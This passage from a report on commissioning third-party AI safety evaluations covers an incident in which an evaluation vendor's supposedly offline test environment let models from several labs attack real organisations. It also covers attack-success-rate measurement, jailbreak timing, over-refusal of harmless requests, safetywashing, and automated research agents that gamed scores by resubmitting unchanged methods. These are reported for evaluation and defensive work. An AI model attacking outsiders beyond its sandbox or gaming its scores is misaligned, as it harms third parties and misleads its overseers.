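An open connection also makes it unclear what the evaluation measured. A score from an offline test is supposed to show what a model can do without outside help, but if the environment was online, some successes may have depended on something the model looked up or downloaded. The scores don't show what a model could do with the internet either, since a model that believes it is offline may never try to go online.

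The runs that attacked outsiders were too few to affect the average much. Runs that used the internet harmlessly could have affected it more, but nobody has published how many there were. Suppose a model passes 300 of 1,000 runs, and the logs show that 60 of the passes and 40 of the failures involved the internet. If all 60 passes depended on the internet, the score would have been 24% offline. If none of them did, and all 40 failures happened because the model wasted its time on outside targets, it would have been 34%. Leaving out all 100 runs could bias the result, just as leaving out cheating attempts can, so it is better to repeat them in a closed environment.

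Some tasks may also have had targets that the model could not reach. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July, Claude could not reach its simulated target or had trouble doing so. If a target was unreachable, failing the task did not show that the model lacked the skill being tested, and counting the failure could have made its score too low. A developer that relied on that score could have released the model with weaker safeguards than it needed. Nothing in the public accounts shows that this happened. Neither Anthropic's July account nor OpenAI's statement reports whether the companies recalculated any scores.

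### The dispute over Irregular's account

In its postmortem, Irregular attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue that "originated from a single evaluation scenario", and says they do not describe materially separate incidents. The postmortem covers only the case of the matching name in detail and does not state how many incidents there were.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security experts criticised the wording of Irregular's postmortem and what it left out. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also complained that outsiders could not verify anything in the post, because it gave no dates, no criteria for judging the fixes and no names of the people responsible for them. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec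 was unimpressed by the argument that monitoring is difficult, saying "this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

Anthropic's account supports Woodward. It describes three different fictional scenarios in the first three incidents, which is hard to reconcile with there being only one scenario. The scenarios could still have shared one faulty network setting, and Irregular may have meant only that. But a buyer needs to know how many scenarios used the setting, because each may have produced unreliable scores.

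The public disclosures also don't establish how many organisations were harmed. Anthropic reported four incidents, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each, for a total of nine. The number of organisations harmed could be smaller, because Irregular says that models from different developers attacked the same domain, or larger, because Anthropic has said that the January incident affected more than one third party.

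Irregular also wrote that it had timed the postmortem to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google, a fourth customer, had not commented publicly by then, although Irregular had told it about the breaches in July. Readers in August therefore had reason to believe they knew about every customer involved. Irregular could have prevented this by stating the number of customers in the postmortem, even without naming them.

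Some of the criticism goes too far. The postmortem states that Irregular ensured the affected third parties were notified, although The Record reports that Irregular did not say whether it had notified them. Checking names again before each run could catch a name that the first search missed, but Woodward argued that it would help only if the real domain had appeared after Irregular designed the exercise.

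Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the postmortem. In September, its spokesperson Josef Laor told Bloomberg that the company had taken immediate action and had resolved all known issues weeks earlier. In November, Lahav added that the isolation controls had not been set up. Neither of them gave a total. METR's investigation may eventually provide one for Anthropic's runs. METR and Anthropic initially agreed on eight weeks, with an option to extend, but METR appears not to have published its findings yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report was a separate project.

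The companies also disagree about how much the fault explains. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the case as a problem of managing a supplier, not of developers losing control of their models. Anthropic held a similar view in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning parts of the malicious-software incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection let the models reach real companies, but it doesn't fully explain why the models attacked them.

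### What buyers can ask for

Buyers can require the vendor to check its environment and keep evidence of the result. They can't easily avoid this kind of fault by changing vendors, because there are few to choose from and another could make the same mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in August that they would continue to work with Irregular.

Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing on the setup of each exercise with its customers. Before a run, the two sides could sign a list like this:

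| Assumption | Check | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The environment can't reach the internet | The buyer's program tries to contact a server that the buyer owns | Buyer |
| Invented names don't match real companies or websites | A new search before every run | Vendor |
| The task can be solved inside the environment | A reference solution succeeds | Vendor |
| The model knows what is off limits | Both sides read the exact instructions | Buyer and vendor |

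The last row matters because a false statement about the environment can mislead the model. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

The buyer should write the connectivity test itself, or hire someone other than the vendor to do it. The test has to run on every machine the model can use, since closing the connection on one leaves the others open. The buyer should also run it on a machine that is deliberately online. If it reports no connection there, the test is broken and its results from the closed environment are unreliable. If each test takes ten seconds, testing 141,006 runs would take about 390 hours of machine time, which is very little compared with runs that can last more than ten hours each.

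Anthropic also wants partners to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the evaluation begins. This takes longer than a simple connection test, but it can reveal weaknesses that such a test would miss, including some of the kind behind the Hugging Face attack. If these checks take a day, they use up a third to a half of Irregular's usual turnaround, so the developer would have to order the evaluation earlier or accept a later release.

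A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, proposes that every run leave a "receipt" to help find faults afterwards. A receipt might record that run 20417 took place on 12 May in version 41 of the environment, with a particular model, its filters off and a given list of targets. It would also record where to find the transcript and what network access the run actually had. The network access has to be tested, because if Irregular had copied in the intended setting, every receipt would have listed the environment as offline.

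With such records, a vendor that discovers a fault in versions 38 to 44 can look up the affected runs in minutes. Anthropic had to search transcripts for signs of internet access, and that search missed the January incident. Buyers also need to keep transcripts for months. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so a policy of deleting transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence.

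If each transcript takes up 20 megabytes, storing 141,006 of them would require about 2.8 terabytes and cost roughly $70 a month at $25 per terabyte. Confidentiality is a bigger problem than cost, because after an incident the transcripts can contain the victims' passwords and customer data as well as the vendor's and developer's secrets. The buyer should limit access to a few investigators and agree in advance on who else may see the transcripts. Irregular also wants a framework for sharing transcripts in place before an incident.

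Records help the buyer only if the vendor has to use them. The SC Media commentary points out that incident clauses usually cover harm within one customer's engagement. It proposes that the vendor must also notify a buyer of any serious fault in an environment that the buyer's runs used, even if the vendor found the fault while working for another customer. The buyer could then ask which of its past runs were affected. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether a contract required this. A smaller customer might not have been told as quickly.

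A vendor worried that a notice to one buyer will expose another can include only the fault, the dates and the recipient's own run numbers. The recipient may still guess who else was involved, because there are only a handful of large AI developers, but this risk matters less than telling it that its safety results could be wrong. If the vendor also fears having to report every minor bug, the contract can limit the duty to faults that could have let a model out of the test environment, changed the targets or altered the scores.

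The contract should also settle who informs the outside organisations and how quickly. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its announcement had not discovered the intrusions themselves and knew of them only because they were told. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily announced their incidents to the public. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports that Google told the Guardian it had seen no need for a public statement because its model had done no damage. Other users of Irregular's evaluations would still have benefited from knowing that a fourth developer had found the same fault.

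## Measures of progress in safety

A skilled evaluation in a properly closed environment gives the buyer a list of flaws, but the model is no safer until somebody fixes them and checks that the fixes work. A buyer that wants to know whether its money reduced the danger therefore needs more than the figures that are easiest to collect.

Suppose a developer pays a vendor to find ways in which its new model might help fraudsters, fixes what it can, and has the vendor test the model again. It could measure progress at four levels:

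| Level | Example | How to improve the figure without making anyone safer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The vendor wrote 12,000 prompts in 400 hours | Have a chatbot write more prompts |
| Findings | It reported 20 flaws | Report one flaw as five |
| Outcomes | The developer fixed 16 flaws, and 10 stayed fixed on retest | Retest with the old prompts only |
| Risk | Fewer people lose money to fraudsters who use the model | Make abuse harder to report |

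The figures become more useful but harder to obtain further down the table. Findings are ambiguous even when the vendor counts them honestly, because a fall from 20 flaws to 8 may only reflect a weaker search. The estimates of unfound flaws described earlier help to detect a weaker search.

### Attack success rate

An attack success rate is nominally the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers usually report the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded instead. That share depends on how many attempts each request gets.

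If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The number of attempts can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose Model A always complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 90, while Model B has a 1% chance of complying with each of the 100 every time it is asked. Model B looks safer if each request is tried once, because it complies with about 1% of them on average and Model A complies with 10%. Model A looks safer if each request is tried 100 times, because Model B then complies at least once with about 63% of them and Model A still complies with 10%.

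| Attempts per request | Model A's attack success rate | Model B's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 392 | 10% | 98% |

Model B is safer if people ask only once but far more dangerous if they keep trying, so a buyer should report the rates for both one attempt and many.

Chouldechova and colleagues draw on a real comparison in which researchers reported an 89% success rate for a new attack method and 31% for an older one on the same Llama 2 model. The new method chose the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. The two rates therefore don't show which method is better.

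Repetition alone can account for much of an attack's apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 published requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any attack, at a setting that makes its answers more varied. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. In the study that supplied the requests, the best attack method had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact. Even so, a vendor that sells sophisticated attacks should have to show that they work better than repeating the original request.

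The choice of requests matters as much. The same 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The original study reported success rates above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models, but answering acceptable requests doesn't make a model unsafe.

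The judge that decides whether an attack worked can also make two equally safe models appear to differ. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues give, both models comply with half of the requests and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first model, the judge detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successful, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. In practice, one group of researchers found that both of their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

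A test has to be large when successful attempts are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concentrates on this case because small evaluations give wide margins of error and unreliable comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 2% to 1% at the usual significance level, a buyer would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each version of the model. With 200 attempts on each, the buyer would expect about 4 successes before the fix and 2 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

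Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what counts as success before the test, comparing only rates calculated in the same way, checking that the test requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. A contract can require all four, and can let the vendor keep some of the requests secret from the developer. These conditions apply to comparisons, but a single transcript in which the model plans a whole scam is useful regardless of the success rate.

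### Expert hours needed to break the safeguards

Another measure is how long an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards. This is easier to interpret than a percentage, since fewer people can carry out an attack that takes a specialist seven hours than one that takes ten minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. At the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

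Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI warns that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic attacks that anyone could find. Even within a single model, safeguards against biological misuse could take much longer to break than those covering other subjects. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect. A developer that reports results only for its best-defended subject could therefore show a fortyfold improvement even if its safeguards against fraud had not improved.

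The hours also depend on the attacker. If three testers need 2, 9 and 30 hours, the average is almost 14, but a determined criminal group may be closer to the fastest tester. Once a working attack is published, others may need only minutes. A vendor could raise the figure by assigning weaker testers or, if it charges by the hour, by working slowly. A buyer should therefore record the fastest time as well as the average, use testers of similar skill each time, and report an unsuccessful 40-hour attempt as "more than 40 hours" instead of dropping it.

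AISI notes that even when someone breaks the safeguards, the model's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. An uplift study measures risk more directly by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. AISI reports that the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). A developer could run such a study with the safeguards on and off. If people do equally well in both conditions, the safeguards aren't reducing this risk. But a study can make a dangerous model look harmless if participants have too little time or don't try.

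### Flaws fixed and still fixed

A simple count of flaws gives a rude answer the same weight as a complete plan for defrauding pensioners. The buyer can instead weight flaws by severity, as it would weight labelling errors. Suppose the fraud team finds 20 flaws, of which 2 are critical, 6 major and 12 minor. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the total is 50 points. The vendor may be tempted to call its discoveries critical and the developer to call them minor, so the contract should define the severity classes by what a fraudster could do with the answer.

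The developer reports that it has fixed 16 of the 20 flaws, or 80%. If those were 1 critical, 5 major and 10 minor flaws, it has removed 35 of the 50 points, or 70%. A developer can raise the unweighted share by fixing the easy flaws first. It can raise either figure by deciding afterwards that some of the findings weren't flaws. The list should therefore not change after the two sides agree on it, and the developer should give a written reason for each flaw it declines to fix.

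A fix may also work only for the prompt that exposed the flaw. A model that no longer writes a fake letter from a bank might still write one from a tax office. To check for this, the vendor writes several variants of each attack, shows the developer a few and keeps the rest for the retest. If 6 of the 16 fixed flaws return on the unseen variants, the recurrence rate is 37.5% and half of the original 20 are still fixed. If 3 of those 6 are major and 3 minor, the lasting fixes account for 23 of the 50 points, or 46%.

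The measured recurrence rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a fixed flaw still has a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt, a vendor that tries 20 variants five times each has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 5% for a vendor that tries five variants once each. A developer could therefore lower its reported recurrence rate by asking for a short retest.

Outside evaluators often can't retest. NPR quotes Patricia Paskov of AVERI describing evaluation as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before release. But Brundage and his colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess the risks. The contract should include a retest of the version the public will use.

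Testing the model both with and without its safeguards also helps, as the research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. Suppose two models each help with 6% of fraud requests, but without safeguards one would help with 60% and the other with 8%. Only the first depends heavily on its safeguards, so the buyer should worry much more about someone removing them. FAR.AI's survey of early-2025 models found that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1's dangerous capabilities, but not yet for those of its successor, o3.

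### Harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the buyer also tests it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a bank employee asking how to recognise a fake invoice. If the model refuses 20 of 500 such requests before the fixes and 55 afterwards, its refusal rate has risen from 4% to 11%. At a million such requests a month, it would refuse another 70,000. A developer can hide this problem by testing on obviously harmless requests, such as recipes, so the test requests should come from people who work in the relevant field.

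Some safety scores reward indiscriminate suspicion. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and decides whether each is safe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model finds. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time and finds all of them, which gives:

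F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

A program that always answers "unsafe" scores higher than five of the 21 real models, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records as safe, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records is a better score here, because the program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.5.

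### Safetywashing

A new model can get a higher safety score simply because it is more capable, even if nobody did any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting such gains as progress in safety, and tests how many safety benchmarks make this possible.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varies most from one model to another. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative value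 means that more capable models tend to rank as less safe.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| Recognising ordinary moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 29% |
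| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. They also showed that the choice of metric can change the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with the accuracy of language models because it partly rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

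"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) recommends that researchers report how closely scores on new safety benchmarks correlate with models' capability, and that they design benchmarks for which this correlation is low. It also recommends that developers claim an improvement in safety only when it is larger than greater capability would explain.

The main reply is that a measure can track capability and still matter. If a more capable model invents fewer drug doses, its users are safer whether or not anyone intended it. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They expect real safety properties that track capability to improve as models grow, and argue that researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. They also warn that overall risk can rise even as these properties improve, because more capable models contain more knowledge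 about weapons. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, since randomly drawn scores would also have a correlation near zero.

How to use the correlation depends on the buyer's question. A hospital choosing between two models wants the one that invents fewer doses, whatever the reason. A developer asking whether its red-teaming contract achieved anything has to separate the effect of the fixes from the effect of a bigger model, which it can do by testing the same model before and after the fixes. Ren and colleagues consider a rule to test this way too weak for the research community, because people ignore such norms once a benchmark becomes popular, but a developer can enforce it through the contract.

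Later tests suggest that the link between safety and capability varies too much for a general rule. Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The correlation between R-Judge and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when they scored R-Judge by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they scored it by the share of safe records that a model judged safe. AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and thinks the developer's investment in defences matters more.

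Wang and colleagues also found that different benchmarks ranked different models as safest. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it labelled 96% of the safe records unsafe, the worst result of the 18. It was also among the weakest models at science questions. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish refusal from failure, so an agent that can't complete a harmful task may score as safe as one that refuses to.

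Correlations based on only a few models can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. Their figures are also provisional, because they ran each model only once per benchmark and planned some later tests after seeing earlier results. A vendor that claims its test is independent of capability should state how many models it used.

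### What developers did with outside findings

Evaluations can make a model safer only if somebody acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard, looked for public evidence that developers act on evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

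One study classed 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). Forty of the 211 findings were taken up in public policy, but only one case involved binding action.

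Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response, because the count excludes fixes that a company made quietly or announced without crediting the evaluator. A company may have good reasons for silence, since a detailed announcement could help attackers. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings without a recorded response, the true share with a response would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth. A developer could also improve its record by crediting evaluators for changes it had already planned.

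Still, the study is good evidence that the public can't check whether outside evaluations lead to fixes. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, transport and other industries, and recommended formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up. A buyer can include a small version of these procedures in a contract that requires a decision on each critical flaw within, say, ten working days, names the person responsible, and lets the vendor confirm the fix.

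### Ten defined failures and a hidden test

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, shows how much a project can learn by defining the failures first. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train the failure out of a small model, tested each one for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared their results.

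Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 75%, it has closed 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5% of the gap to 100%. The shares for each benchmark were combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. This discourages agents from improving only the easy benchmarks. The formula is less suitable for scores that start high, because a chance rise from 90% to 92% counts as closing 20% of the gap.

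The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and checked the remaining ones in three ways:

- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents didn't know it existed, and the operating system kept its data out of their reach. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
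- **Simulated conversations.** An auditing tool called Petri placed the models in adversarial scenarios of up to five turns. The chosen methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and length.
- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size.

The Petri result is the most convincing of these because Chen and colleagues had already used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to send to the other two checks. Choosing the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's performance, so they treated Petri as the real test. They also found that training against only one benchmark produced gains that didn't carry over to other tests, so a buyer that scores a vendor's fixes on a single benchmark may be paying for little real improvement.

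Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. If scores vary by three points from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Only one of the flagged attempts reached the top three for its failure. However, the monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and related models tend to miss the same things, so the true rate of cheating could be higher.

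In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the main study's, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's Petri score and the final result was also a Petri score.

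Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raise the broader objection that automated safety research could look compelling and still contain serious errors, even if the agents aren't sabotaging anything. If neither people nor other agents noticed the errors, everyone would be falsely confident. The danger is greatest in tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues accept the point and limit their claim to failures that somebody can already measure. They didn't test whether the gains last after further training on other tasks, and a failure outside the ten they measured could have become worse without affecting their scores.

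### A scorecard for one contract

The developer that commissioned the fraud tests can now compare its measures. The vendor tests the same model with the same judge in both rounds, using 200 harmful requests that the developer has never seen.

| Measure | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Agreed flaws still open on the original prompts | 20 (50 points) | 4 (15 points) |
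| Agreed flaws still open on unseen variants | 20 (50 points) | 10 (27 points) |
| Critical flaws still open | 2 | 1 |
| Attack success rate, 1 attempt per request | 12% | 3% |
| Attack success rate, 100 attempts per request | 71% | 58% |
| Fastest expert break | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 11% |
| General knowledge test | 82% | 82% |

A press release could truthfully state that the developer had fixed 80% of the flaws and cut successful attacks by three-quarters, and that the safeguards had become six times harder to break. Someone who read only the other rows might conclude that the contract had failed.

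The two attack success rates are compatible. People who ask once are now much less likely to get help, but a fraudster who keeps trying will still succeed with most requests. The drop from 71% to 58% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the improvement is probably real but may be small. Six flaws recurred, which suggests that one reason is that the developer trained the model to recognise particular prompts rather than the schemes behind them.

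The rise in refusals suggests that some of the fall from 12% to 3% may come from the model refusing requests merely because they mention banks. The developer can check by reading the 35 additional refusals. If most of them come from one clumsy rule, the developer can correct it and run both tests again. The knowledge score did not change, so the model probably did not become safer merely by becoming less competent, although a general test could miss a loss of skill in finance.

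The developer should not average these results, because a good result for casual users would then offset the open critical flaw. It would do better to set a few limits in advance, such as no open critical flaws, refusal of at most 5% of harmless requests, and a success rate below 30% after 100 attempts. This model fails all three and needs another round of fixes before release.

The vendor has still done what it was paid for. It found the flaws, kept the variants secret and reported that the fixes were incomplete. The developer is responsible for the repairs. If the vendor's fee had depended on a lower attack success rate, it would have had a reason to attack less skilfully the second time. The developer should pay in full and book the next retest.
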